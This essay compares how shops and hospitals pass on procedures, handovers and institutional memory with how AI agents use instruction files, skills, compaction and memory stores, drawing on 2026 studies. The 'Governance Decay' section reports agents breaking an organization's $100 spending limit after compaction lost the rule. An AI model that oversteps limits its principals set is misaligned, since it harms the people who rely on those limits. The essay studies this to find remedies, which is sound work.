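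Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether these files help. They collected 138 programming tasks from 12 little-known repositories whose developers had written one, and added 300 tasks from SWE-bench, an established set of real bug reports from popular projects. Four agents attempted each task both without a file and with one written by a model. They also attempted the 138 new tasks with the developers' own file. An attempt succeeded if the resulting code passed all the tests.

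The files made little difference to success. Those written by models lowered the success rate by 0.5% on SWE-bench and 2% on the new tasks, and those written by developers raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the models'. The models' files raised the cost of running the agents by 20% and 23% respectively, and the developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

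The Ontario staff may not have really used the checklist. Gloaguen and colleagues could check whether their agents followed instructions, because they had a record of every action the agents took. When a file mentioned a particular tool for installing software, the agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file did not mention it. They also ran more tests and read more of the code. The instructions mostly did not help, even though the agents followed them.

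Many files contained an overview of the repository, but agents with an overview took no fewer steps to reach the code they needed to change. They could already find it by searching. One of the weaker models even lost time looking for the file and reading it, sometimes more than once, when the scaffold had already given it the text.

The test may understate the files' value. It measured only whether the code worked, not whether a file got an agent to respect the team's style or avoid a security risk. All the projects used Python, which models know well, and the models tested date from 2025. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out files written by models and limiting the others to requirements that an agent would not find elsewhere in the project. In the shop, this would mean telling a new manager about the freezer that trips the fuse, but not that the milk is in the fridge.

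The evidence on efficiency is mixed. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which such files reduced the time agents took and the amount of text they processed. It criticizes that study for not controlling how the agent receives the instructions, and compares giving the agent the whole file from the start with giving it a hint about where to look things up.

### Skills written by people and by models

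Agent developers use "skill" to mean a folder of written instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with ready-made programs and examples. The agent first sees only a short description of each skill and opens the folder if the skill seems relevant. Skills are much closer to standard operating procedures than AGENTS.md files are, because they explain how to do a type of work rather than describe a particular project. About two million skills were in circulation when Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) set out to measure what they contribute in *SkillsBench*.

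The study used 87 tasks from eight fields, including finance, science and office work. Most would take a specialist between one and four hours. For each task, people wrote skills that covered the general type of problem without giving away the answer. Eighteen combinations of model and scaffold attempted every task three times with the skills and three times without. The average success rate was 33.9% without the skills and 50.5% with them, and every combination improved. Within each family of models, the agents took little or no extra time when they had the skills.

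In one task, agents had to use flow records to identify rivers at risk of flooding. Without a skill, they improvised and succeeded 1.9% of the time. With a skill that named the statistical method American government hydrologists use and explained how to apply it, they succeeded 68.5% of the time. The models could already do the calculation, but they needed to be told which one the profession expects.

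Skills did much better than AGENTS.md files, partly because they supplied knowledge that the agent lacked and could not easily find in its working folder. The gain from skills was 28.8 percentage points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering, where models already have plenty of relevant training.

The 16.6-point gain that Li and colleagues report also depends on their choice of tasks and skills. They excluded tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and tasks that agents could manage without guidance, and they took their skills from the best quarter of those available. The gain is therefore an estimate of how much good procedures help where they are needed. An organization that installs a hundred skills of ordinary quality should expect a smaller gain.

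Agents did better with fewer skills and shorter instructions. Tasks with up to three skills gained 18 or 19 points, while those with four or more gained 10. The five tasks with the longest instructions gained almost nothing, though five is too few to be sure. On 13 of the 87 tasks, skills made the agents slightly worse. Sometimes the instructions prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked, or led the agent to abandon a better approach of its own. Cohen and Bacdayan's players had a similar problem, although they were following a habit rather than a text.

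The weakest model in the study gained the least, 4.1 points. This supports Simon's comparison of administration to acting, in which a good script needs a competent cast. The gain also depended on the scaffold. Without skills, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 42% to 43% of tasks in two scaffolds. With the same skills, it reached 61% in one and 53% in the other.

Li and colleagues also had three agents write their own skills. Each agent studied a task and wrote a procedure in one session, and a fresh copy tried to solve the task with it in another. All three scored 8 to 12 points lower than they did with no skills. Some of the solvers never opened the skill folder, and others trusted instructions that were wrong but stated with confidence. For a task that involved measuring a patient's vital signs by radar, the human experts' skill included several cross-checks, while the agent's version instead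 relied on a single program that failed to flag its own implausible results.

This result doesn't show whether agents can write good procedures from experience. Li and colleagues told the first session not to solve the task, so it had to write a procedure for work it had never done, whereas a firm usually writes down a method after someone has made it work. Developers are now building systems that revise skills automatically, but progress will be hard to compare across studies for a while. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), which proposes one such system, notes that its version of SkillsBench shares only 79 of 87 tasks with the version an earlier project used.

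In real use, nobody picks the right skill for each task in advance. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a test described in November, will compare agents that have no skill, one chosen skill, or a whole library to search, each with and without memory from earlier work. Researchers have so far published its design but not its results.

### Reading the procedure every morning

A new shop manager reads the closing procedure on her first evening, glances at it for a week, and then no longer needs it because closing the till has become a habit. An agent that has closed the till three hundred times still needs the procedure as much as it did on the first day, because its parameters have not changed. Skills, as Li and colleagues define them, work without altering the model. The agent therefore does not, in Nelson and Winter's terms, remember by doing.

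Each session therefore depends on the scaffold or the agent to retrieve the right text. If an agent has to look up the closing procedure itself and does so on 95% of days, it will close the shop without it on about twelve days in a 250-day working year. The scaffold can prevent this by loading the procedure every time. That is sensible for closing the till, but the shop has dozens of procedures, and an agent that reads them all each morning will cost more to run and may follow one that does not apply.

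The agent does have some advantages over a human manager. It cannot form a habit of signing without counting just by doing so all month, unless it has saved notes that encourage it. When head office changes the rules, it can send every shop the new text the same night, with no habits to break. It can also move the text to a different model, whereas it could never transfer a manager's experience to another person.

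But the agent also loses what people add to a procedure without noticing, such as the manager's habit of stopping when the till total is oddly round. Cohen and Bacdayan observed that people find procedural memory hard to put into words, and this becomes a practical problem for whoever writes the agent's instructions.

Developers can turn repetition into something like habit by training the model further on examples of the work. Gloaguen and colleagues note that companies already train their models to use the tools in their own scaffolds, and that this can substantially improve the models' programming. Such training benefits everyone who uses the model for that kind of work. It is harder for a single grocery shop, because training a model for one specialty is expensive and can make it worse at other things. The shop would also have to decide which of its last three hundred evenings were worth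 imitating.

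## What is lost when work changes hands?

A handover (or handoff) is the transfer of unfinished work, and responsibility for it, from one worker to the next. A shop chain's written procedures cover how to order milk, but not a ten-crate shortfall in this week's delivery. Whoever read the supplier's reply has to tell the next manager about that before going home. An agent goes through a handover whenever one session ends and another begins, and through something similar whenever the scaffold compacts its context.

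### What the next worker needs to know

Much of the evidence on handovers comes from hospitals, where the night shift is especially risky. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* points out that the doctor on duty at night looks after more patients, does not know most of them, and has less supervision. Amy Starmer of Boston Children's Hospital and her team developed I-PASS so that doctors would cover the same five things about every patient.

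The I stands for illness severity, which comes first so that the incoming doctor knows whom to worry about. P is the patient summary, which covers why the patient came in, what has happened since, what the doctors now think and what they plan. A is the action list of tasks still to do. The first S, situation awareness and contingency planning, covers what might go wrong overnight and what to do if it does. The second S is synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor repeats the main points and the outgoing one corrects any misunderstanding while still in the room.

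The same elements work for a supplier order. Suppose a shop manager handing over to a colleague on Tuesday evening wrote the same poor note as the agent did earlier, "milk ordered, 40 crates", and also left out the supplier's reply.

An I-PASS-style note would start with the urgency: the shop will run out of milk on Friday unless someone acts by noon on Wednesday. The summary would add that she ordered ten more crates than usual because a school has reserved twelve for Friday, and that the supplier has confirmed only thirty for Thursday. The note would then list the two remaining actions, ordering ten crates from the backup supplier and correcting the stock sheet, which still shows forty. If the backup supplier has none, the shop should limit customers to two cartons each and keep the school's crates aside.

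The reason for the order matters as much as the numbers, because without it the incoming manager might notice that thirty crates is the normal amount and sensibly do nothing. In the last step, she repeats the plan and asks whether the backup supplier delivers on Thursdays. It doesn't. The outgoing manager had not thought of that, so no one could have found the problem by reading the note.

### Did I-PASS make patients safer?

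*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of I-PASS with trainee doctors in children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. Each hospital recorded errors for six months, spent six months introducing the program, and then recorded errors again in the same six months of the next year. Research nurses searched the records of 10,740 admissions for incidents. Pairs of physicians who did not know which period an incident came from then decided whether it was an error and whether it had done harm.

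Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100 admissions. Handovers took only slightly longer, at 2.5 minutes per patient instead of 2.4, and doctors spent as much time with patients and families as before.

The study had no control group, so the hospitals might have improved anyway, a problem that also affects the early research on surgical checklists. The nurses knew which period they were recording, and the paired physicians agreed on only about 70% of their classifications. One result supports the program, though. Harm that nobody could have prevented stayed about the same (3.0 events per 100 admissions before and 2.8 after). It would probably have fallen too if the later patients had been healthier or the nurses had searched less thoroughly.

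Other results are harder to explain. Handovers became more complete at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. Medication errors, about half of the total at the start, barely changed. The hospitals also introduced the I-PASS mnemonic alongside a two-hour workshop, role-playing, senior doctors who watched handovers and gave feedback, and a poster campaign, so the study can't show how much the mnemonic would achieve alone.

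Keeping the habit going takes effort too. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* identifies compliance as the program's most evident weakness, and cites a 2016 study in which a structured electronic form raised it from 73% to 96%. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) found that orthopedic handovers were still much better after 18 months, but readmissions and several complications did not change significantly. Such outcomes depend on much besides handovers, so this is only weak evidence against I-PASS, but it does mean that better notes are not proof of safer care.

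### Anthropic's engineers without memories

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares a long-running agent to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the shift before. When the company's developers asked agents to build whole web applications, such as a copy of its chat site, they kept seeing two failures. Some agents attempted everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature. The next session had to guess what had happened and spent much of its time getting the application to work again. Later in a project, a new session would sometimes see that many features worked and declare the job finished.

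Anthropic responded with a scaffold that makes the first session different from the rest. In that session, an initializer (the model with special instructions) turns the user's short request into a detailed list of features. The list for the chat site had more than 200 features, each with testing steps and initially marked as failing. The initializer also creates a progress file, writes a script to start the application, and makes the first entry in Git, a program that stores every saved version of the code.

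In *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, Prabaker and Wilson (2026), two Anthropic employees, describe the later sessions. The agent reads the progress file, starts the application and runs a quick test to check that it still works. It picks one failing feature, builds it, and tries it out in a browser as a user would. If the feature works, the agent saves the code to the version history and marks the feature as passing. The scaffold then starts a new session, and the cycle repeats until every feature passes.

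In I-PASS terms, the feature list is a thorough action list and the progress file is a summary. The quick test at the start partly substitutes for synthesis by the receiver, since it can show that the application is broken even though the notes describe it as working, but it can't show that the new session has misunderstood the notes. Warnings and contingency plans reach the next session only if an agent thinks to write them down.

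Limiting each session to one feature may matter as much as the files, because most handovers then fall between jobs, when there is little unfinished work to explain. A shop manager does the same when she finishes counting the till before handing over the keys.

### Compaction or a fresh start?

The scaffold relies on context resets rather than compaction. *Harness design for long-running application development*, a later Anthropic post, explains that compaction preserves continuity but also whatever has gone wrong in the session. A reset clears those problems, but the next session depends entirely on the notes, and each reset adds delay and cost.

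Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it approached what it took to be its context limit, a behavior Anthropic's developers call context anxiety. They preferred resets to compaction because resets fixed this and compaction did not. When they ran the same scaffold with Claude Opus 4.5, the behavior was gone, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets had become "dead weight". Prabaker and Wilson date the change one model later, to Opus 4.6. Either way, resets went from essential to unnecessary within a generation or two, which is a reason to keep retesting any scaffold.

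Agents that run without context resets still need good notes. Prabaker and Wilson warn that each compaction loses information and that the summaries can drift. They recommend keeping on disk an up-to-date description of the project and a dated log of what the agent tried, which bugs turned up, and whether each fix worked. The log records failed attempts, which a list of finished work leaves out and a new session may otherwise repeat.

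### Taking over a half-finished job

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) tested how much such notes help by interrupting an agent as it worked on 75 real bug reports, most of which would take a person between fifteen minutes and a few hours. They stopped it after its first change to the code, after its first test result, or after its first change following a failed test, which gave 181 handover points. At each point, a successor received the half-changed code either alone or with the full record of the first agent's actions, free-form notes, or notes in a fixed format. Three open models of similar size took turns as the successor.

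All three kinds of information saved a lot of work. The full record cut the median number of steps by 57% to 59% compared with having only the code, and notes cut it by 20% to 46%. Successors processed 42% to 63% less text in total, even though their first prompt was about nine times as long with the full record as with notes. KC and Budathoki call the extra work of rediscovering what a predecessor already knew "handoff debt". It was largest after a failed test, when a successor with only the code couldn't tell what had failed or why the code had changed.

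The gains in success were smaller. When the successor was the same model as its predecessor, it solved 46% of tasks with the code alone, 53% with the full record and 51% with either kind of notes. For two of the three successors, the gains from notes were not statistically significant. The fixed format had fields for changed files, test evidence and remaining doubts, but did no better overall than free-form notes. At about a third of the handover points, the first agent had already fixed the bug and the successor only had to avoid breaking the fix, so the overall success rates overstate how well agents finish someone else's job. Where work remained, successors with only the code solved 14% to 24% of tasks, and the best kind of information raised this to between 24% and 28%.

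A predecessor's account can also do harm. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched between a cheap, weaker model and an expensive, stronger one in the middle of programming tasks. They tested switches in both directions and at seven points, using a pair of Claude models (Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7) and a pair of GPT models (GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol). The incoming model always received the files as the outgoing one had left them, either alone, with the full record, or with a summary by one of the two models. The table gives the share of tasks solved among those still unfinished at the switch.

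| What the incoming model received | Claude, weak to strong | GPT, weak to strong | Claude, strong to weak | GPT, strong to weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 69.2% | 67.5% | 65.6% | 81.0% |
| Summary by outgoing model | 71.8% | 68.8% | 66.8% | 79.8% |
| Summary by incoming model | 69.6% | 68.8% | 63.7% | 80.4% |
| Edited files only | 72.4% | 79.7% | 60.9% | 75.4% |
| *No switch: weaker model throughout* | 60.7% | 58.7% | 54.6% | 63.6% |
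| *No switch: stronger model throughout* | 79.2% | 83.7% | 75.8% | 85.8% |

Hiding the earlier model's reasoning gave the best results when a strong model took over from a weak one, and the worst when a weak model took over from a strong one. A strong model that took over with the full record closed less than half of the gap between the two models. For the Claude pair, continuing from the full record cost $1.61 per task, while discarding the weak model's work and starting again with the strong one cost $0.90 and solved more tasks.

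These results seem to conflict with those of KC and Budathoki, whose successors all did better with the full record. This is probably because the models in their study were closer in ability, so a successor risked less by relying on its predecessor. People also have to decide how much to rely on their predecessors. The newcomer at Three Mile Island was useful partly because he had not spent two hours working from the operators' mistaken explanation. A firm that calls in an expert to rescue a failing project might therefore show them the current state of the work before telling them the previous team's theory of what went wrong.

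### Notes written from notes

In both experiments, the successor knew the aim of the task from the original bug report. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) studied knowledge that agents had to work out for themselves, using 56 small text-based worlds, each with hidden rules. In one, two of the four lamps show how to set two dials, and everything stops if the player takes too long. A 300-character note can state all the rules of a world. Agents that received such a note from the designer almost always succeeded, while agents with no note almost always failed at first.

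Liu then compared two ways of learning over eight attempts, or "lives". In the first, a single agent played all eight and remembered everything. In the second, a chain of eight agents played one life each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. The starting position changed every time, so a note was useful only if it contained a general rule. All six models learned less through the chain, losing between 19% and 48% of what the single agent gained from experience. For most models, the chain of eight did about as well as a single agent after four lives.

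To find the cause, Liu added two more chains. In one, each new agent received the complete record of all earlier lives instead of a note. In the other, each new agent still received only 300 characters, but the writer of the note could consult the complete record. Let $M$ be the average score of the single agent with its full memory, $F$ that of the chain with full records, $C$ that of the chain whose writers saw the record, and $R$ that of the ordinary chain. The loss then splits into three parts:

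$$M - R = (M - F) + (F - C) + (C - R)$$

The first part is the loss from changing agents, the second is the loss from shortening the record to 300 characters once, and the third is the loss from writing each note from the previous note. On the ten worlds where GPT-6.1 Sol lost most, the scores out of 5 were $M = 4.24$, $F = 4.29$, $C = 3.47$ and $R = 1.65$. The total loss of 2.59 is therefore −0.05 + 0.82 + 1.82. Changing agents caused no loss, and writing each note from the previous note caused 70% of the total.

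That 70% may be somewhat too high, because Liu chose these worlds for their large losses, and some of the chains in them may have been unlucky. Across all 56 worlds, letting writers see the record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 loss, or about 60%. A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Terra, recovered only 40% on its own ten worst worlds, and lost about as much from compressing the record once.

When one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes stated a rule correctly, the next note kept it 89% of the time, but when a note lacked a rule, the next one added it only 14% of the time. A rule that takes several lives to discover first appears as a few odd observations. No single agent sees enough of them to understand the rule, so each agent leaves them out of its note, and the next agent cannot combine them with its own. Almost nothing was lost in worlds that a single agent could master within two lives.

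Allowing a longer note helped more than changing the instructions for writing it. On the difficult worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.65 with the ordinary request for a note, 1.98 when Liu asked it to revise the inherited note, and 1.57 when he asked for a ledger of what it had confirmed, ruled out and left open. Raising the limit to 1,500 characters brought the score to 3.83, probably because a longer note has room for observations that the writer cannot yet explain.

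A shop could lose knowledge in the same way. Suppose the freezer fails on three Mondays in a row, each time under a different manager, because a Monday delivery blocks its air vent. If each manager writes only "freezer failed, restarted it", none of them will see the pattern. To find it, the shop would need to keep the original entries and have someone read several weeks of them together.

Liu recommends that agents do the same, storing the raw record outside the context and writing each new summary from it. Anthropic's Managed Agents service already keeps such a record, and agents can retrieve parts of it. But rereading the whole record is expensive. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) estimates that having Claude Fable 5 summarize a session that nearly fills its context would cost $13 and take over 26 minutes. Few developers would accept that expense and delay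 before every reply, which is why most agents build each summary on the last one. A full rereading could still be worthwhile once a night, at the end of a shift.

### Rules that vanish in a summary

A summary has to be shorter than what it replaces, and its writer cannot know which details will matter later. In a mathematical model by Tirmazi and colleagues, an agent compresses its history into a message of limited length, and only then learns which question it has to answer from that message. They proved that the shortest message that keeps errors below a given rate is exactly as long as in one-way communication, a well-studied problem in which one person sends a single message to another, who must then answer a question without writing back. Computer scientists have already worked out the minimum length for many kinds of question, and those minimums also apply to compaction, however the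 summary is written.

Current summaries fall well short of these limits on at least one task. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service 15,000 items and told it the summary would be used only to check whether a given item had been among them. When they then asked about individual items, the answers were close to random guesses. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for this purpose, made far fewer errors in the same space. Few agents need to remember 15,000 items this way, and one that does should keep them in a file. But the result is a reason not to trust a summary to preserve a long list, such as a shop's stock.

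Standing rules are especially likely to be lost, because they may be unrelated to the task in progress when the summary is written. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested this by giving agents a rule, such as a ban on purchases above $100, followed by a long stretch of unrelated work and then a request that would break the rule. With the full history available, none of the seven models broke it. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of cases, and two of the models did so in 59%. When the summary still contained the rule, violations stayed at or close to zero.

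Rules specific to an organization vanished most easily. Compaction raised violations of these rules by 50 percentage points, but raised violations of general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, by only 6. Models learn the general norms in training and follow them even without a reminder, whereas a rule such as a shop's spending limit exists only in the text the agent receives.

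Chen's test was hard because he asked for very short summaries and then tempted the agent to break the rule it might have lost. A simple remedy, putting the exact text of the rule back after every compaction, reduced violations to zero in the main experiment and used about 47 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Rules in the system message, the fixed instructions that a scaffold sends with every call, were also safe. Chen found some situations in which simple versions of this remedy still fail, but leaving a rule such as a firm's spending limit in an old message is much riskier.

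Newer models may be better at writing their own summaries. *CTXAgent* (Busch, Tacke et al., 2026) let seven models decide when to compact and what to keep, and told them to preserve standing instructions. In sessions of up to 212 turns, most of the strongest models compacted regularly, mostly without a significant drop in their scores. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded as often as in Anthropic's own programming scaffold and cost 34% to 49% less. A model that decides when to compact can wait until it finishes a task, whereas an automatic limit may force a handover in the middle of one. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) trained a small model to summarize, rewarding it when it behaved after a summary as it would have with the full history. The model's success rate rose by 4 to 5 percentage points on two benchmarks.

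### Asking the person who has gone home

All these methods are meant to improve the message. I-PASS also includes a conversation, in which the incoming doctor can ask about whatever the message left out. This is valuable because asking can greatly reduce how much has to be communicated. Suppose the outgoing manager knows the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions about the shop, any one of which might come up tomorrow. A note that is certain to include the answer her successor needs must contain all 1,000, which takes 1,000 bits. If her successor can phone her instead, it takes 10 bits to specify the question (since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$) and one bit to answer it.

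None of the three handover experiments gave the successor this option. KC and Budathoki's first agent wrote its notes before the successor started, and Liu's agents received a note from a predecessor they could not question. Ganz and colleagues came closest to synthesis by the receiver by having the incoming model write the summary. Its summary was no better overall than one by the outgoing model, perhaps because the outgoing model could not correct it.

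An agent could in principle question its predecessor more easily than a person can. A doctor who has worked all night needs to sleep, but a scaffold that has saved a session's full text can reload it and question the model weeks later. The new session would still have to notice that something was missing. A human successor might hear hesitation in the outgoing manager's voice, while an agent that reads "milk ordered, 40 crates" has no reason to ask. A reopened session would also repeat its mistakes with the same confidence, and it could not explain a rule it had never worked out.

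People hand over responsibility along with information. When the incoming doctor repeats the plan, both doctors know who is now in charge of the patient, and the outgoing one can refuse to leave until the plan is clear. In Anthropic's scaffold, the outgoing session ends whether or not its notes are clear to the next one.

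## How do organizations remember, and how do agents?

A handover note covers today's unfinished work. A shop manager also needs to know much older things, such as the discount she promised a regular customer in January or why the chain stopped buying from a certain dairy. This knowledge has to survive hundreds of handovers. Researchers call it institutional memory, meaning what an organization retains from its past in people, records, routines and tools.

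### Six places to keep the past

The best-known theory of institutional memory comes from a 1991 article by James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson. More than 300 articles had cited it by the time *What have scholars retrieved from Walsh and Ungson (1991)?* examined how they used it. Walsh and Ungson held that an organization keeps its memory in six stores. Five are internal, and Helpjuice's *Organizational Memory and Knowledge Repositories* lists them as individuals, culture, procedures, structure and the physical workplace. The sixth is archives outside the organization.

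A grocery shop uses all six. The manager remembers the discount. Her staff warn newcomers about one supplier by calling it "count-twice", a nickname that is part of the shop's culture. The closing procedure requires two people at the till because an employee once stole from it. Under the structure of jobs, only the manager can approve large refunds, because a cashier was once too generous. The milk fridge stands by the back door because crates are heavy. The bank and the suppliers keep their own records of what the shop paid.

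Several of these memory stores keep a decision but lose the reason for it. If a shop put a second person at the till after a theft, a new manager who has never heard of the theft may decide that the second person is a waste of wages.

Walsh and Ungson also described three operations of organizational memory. An organization acquires a memory when someone makes a decision and sees how it turns out, retains it in one or more of the stores, and retrieves it when a similar decision comes up. "Memory" is partly a metaphor here, because a firm has no single mind and depends on what some people choose to record and whether others choose to look at it.

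An agent has much less to draw on. It starts each day in a fresh session, so the store that Walsh and Ungson called "individuals" is almost empty. Instruction files can give it procedures, and a mailbox and a bank account can serve as outside archives, but the agent has to open them, whereas the manager passes the milk fridge ten times a day and notices without trying that it is nearly empty.

Groups of people also have what the psychologist Daniel Wegner called transactive memory, which is knowing who knows what. The manager does not need to understand the freezer if she knows that the clerk does. This saves a lot of learning, but it makes the shop vulnerable because everyone else's habit of asking the clerk becomes useless when he resigns. Agents that run on the same model and read the same files have little transactive memory, since they all have the same information.

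### How fast do organizations forget?

Economists have tried to measure institutional memory by its effect on costs. Factories usually need fewer hours of labor per unit as they gain experience, and a common formula for this learning curve is

$$L = A\,E^{-b}$$

where $L$ is the labor needed for the next unit, $E$ is experience, $b$ is how strongly experience reduces labor, and $A$ is a constant. Traditionally, $E$ is the number of units the factory has ever made, so the formula does not allow it to get worse.

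Lockheed's L-1011 airliner did not fit this formula. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, used the company's records of labor for the 250 planes it built between 1970 and 1984. The hours per plane fell to about a sixth of the first plane's by the 112th, and then rose again. To explain the rise, Benkard let experience fade:

$$E_{t+1} = \delta E_t + q_t$$

Here $q_t$ is the number of planes finished in month $t$, and $\delta$ is the share of experience that lasts from one month to the next. The best estimate of $\delta$ was 0.96. A factory that stopped work for a year would keep $0.96^{12}$, or 61%, of its experience. With Benkard's estimate of 0.63 for $b$, its next plane would then take about 36% more labor than before the stoppage. At a steady $q$ planes a month, $E$ levels off at $q/(1-\delta) = 25q$, so even after twenty years a factory has only as much experience as it would gain from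 25 months of output if none faded.

Earlier studies found faster losses. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple estimated in 1990 that American shipyards in the Second World War lost 15% to 25% of their knowledge each month, as the blogger kingcnut recounts in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*. At those rates, 3% to 14% would remain after a year. Darr, Argote and Epple (1995), in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, followed 36 pizza stores in Pennsylvania for a year and a half. The cost of each pizza fell as a store gained experience, but the stores rapidly lost what they had learned. Of these businesses, the pizza stores most resemble a grocery shop.

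The shipyard figure has not held up. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, returned to the original documents in the National Archives and accounted for changes in what the yards were building, since a yard that switches to a harder ship needs more hours even if it has forgotten nothing. His estimated rates of forgetting were much lower and, in his words, "may well be zero". The blog post puts Thompson's estimates at 3% to 6% a month.

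The aircraft figure is also disputed. Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012) argue that researchers without inside data can mistake other disruptions for forgetting, and that simpler explanations fit at least as well. The Minneapolis Fed describes one of their tests, which compared production costs before and after strikes at Lockheed and at the maker of the MD-80. Costs rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to normal. But supervisors kept working during the strikes, and the strikers came back afterward. Lockheed's strike also lasted only about three months, and Benkard's estimates imply that a strike that long would raise labor per plane by at most 8%. The strikes are therefore weak evidence about what happens when a firm lays people off and later has to train new workers.

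Turnover may cause organizations to forget, but researchers have had trouble showing that it does. Benkard points to a union contract that let senior workers at Lockheed move into vacant jobs and, during layoffs, displace junior colleagues. One opening could put as many as ten people into new positions. Benkard had no data on individual workers, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. According to López and Suñé, in *Turnover-induced Forgetting*, neither the shipyard study nor the pizza study could tie its losses to turnover. Brachet and David (2011), in *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, separated the effect of turnover at ambulance companies from the decay of workers' own skills, and found that skill decay caused a sizable part of the loss.

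López and Suñé recorded who worked every shift on one line in a codfish factory for about a year. For busy periods, the firm added temporary workers to a team of about three experienced cutters. López and Suñé scored each person's experience as the number of shifts they had worked at the job, up to 100. If three beginners join three cutters who each score 100, the average falls to 50, although nobody has left or forgotten anything. Productivity fell when the newcomers arrived, partly because they were afraid of the saw. So a firm can dilute its memory by growing, as well as lose it when people leave.

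### Notes, searchable stores and event logs

Text that an agent saves does not fade with disuse. The agent's difficulties are choosing what to save and finding it again, and developers have tried several designs to address them.

The simplest form of agent memory is a file of notes in the order the agent wrote them, as in Anthropic's scaffold for long projects. This works while the file is short enough for the agent to read each time it starts work. For longer histories, many developers use what Luo and colleagues call vector storage. Software converts each note into a long list of numbers, with similar numbers for notes with similar meanings, and retrieves the notes closest to the agent's current question. Some systems also favor notes that are recent or that the agent has marked as important. Structured stores instead keep facts in tables, or in networks that link people, things and events.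 An agent can look up exactly how many crates of milk are on order in a table, whereas a search by meaning may return five old notes about milk.

A more cautious design separates the record of what happened from an agent's interpretation of it. Programmers often switch between agents from different companies, each of which keeps its own private history. *ESAA-Conversational* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) provides a shared event log that the system adds to but does not rewrite. Ordinary software copies the visible conversation into the log without using a language model. Agents use judgment only to record a decision, with its reason and links to the conversation behind it, or to open, update and close a task.

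The software then produces short files from the log, including a handover summary, a list of decisions and a list of open tasks. Nobody edits these files by hand, so careless corrections cannot make them differ from the log. A new agent reads them first and requests more if needed, such as the last twenty turns of a particular agent's conversation. Each new log entry names the agent that made it, so the log also provides a little transactive memory.

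In the only case study, the log recorded the development of the system itself. Of its 570 events, 562 were turns of conversation and the other eight covered everything else, including decisions and tasks. Automatic capture produced plenty of material, but curation still depended on an agent choosing to do it. The study covers one project by the system's own developer and does not compare the log with ordinary notes.

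The log also leaves out the results of tool calls, which would matter in a shop. When the supplier writes that only thirty crates of milk will come, the agent reads the message through its email tool, so the log would not include it unless the agent mentioned it in conversation.

### A second agent that interrupts

An agent can have information available and still not act on it. It may read a requirement at the start of a task and violate it an hour later while fixing something else, or retry a command that it has already seen fail. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember When It Matters*, call this behavioral state decay. Their remedy is a second model, the memory agent, which monitors the first agent's work and can interrupt it.

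At every step, the memory agent sees the task, the last eight messages and its own memory bank. It first updates the bank, which holds stable facts and requirements, a record of what the working agent has tried, and private notes on progress. It then either writes a short reminder or stays silent. The working agent sees a reminder only in its next call. The memory agent's instructions discourage general advice and anything the working agent can already see.

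Wu and colleagues tested this on 85 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and on 278 simulated customer-service conversations from τ²-Bench, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent. When the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the work, reminders raised its success rate from 37.6% to 45.9% on the command-line tasks and from 55.0% to 61.8% on the conversations. When Opus 4.6 did the work itself, the gains were 2.4 percentage points on the command-line tasks and 2.5 on the conversations. The command-line gain is two extra tasks out of 85, which could easily be luck.

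In one conversation, an airline customer claimed Gold status, although the airline's records showed an ordinary membership. The agent paid compensation on the customer's word when it had no reminders, but relied on the records when it did.

It is less clear which part of the design produced the gains. Wu and colleagues removed one part at a time and also tried Mem0, a general-purpose, searchable memory store for agents. The table shows how often Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in the customer-service conversations.

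| What the working agent received | All 278 conversations | Average of the three industries |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| Reminders when the memory agent chose | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| A reminder at every step | 61.5% | 63.5% |
| Reminders without a memory bank | 60.8% | 61.0% |
| The whole memory bank at every step | 58.6% | 61.5% |
| Search results from Mem0 | 60.8% | 62.1% |

The full system's 61.2% differs from the 61.8% in the main results by two conversations. Wu and colleagues conclude that combining a memory bank with the option to stay silent helps most. They rely on the average of the three industries, which gives the 50 airline conversations as much weight as the 114 from each of the other two. When every conversation is weighted equally, the success counts for four of the five kinds of help differ by at most two. Even reminders from a model with no memory bank did about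 as well, so Sonnet may have benefited mostly from a stronger model monitoring its work.

Reminders can also do harm. The memory agent sometimes stated guesses too confidently or raised needless concerns that led to extra checking. When Wu and colleagues used a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, as the memory agent, the working agent scored 0.693, slightly worse than the 0.709 it scored with no reminders. Training raised the score to 0.734. A small model that can do the job would make the design more practical, because calling a leading model at every step is expensive.

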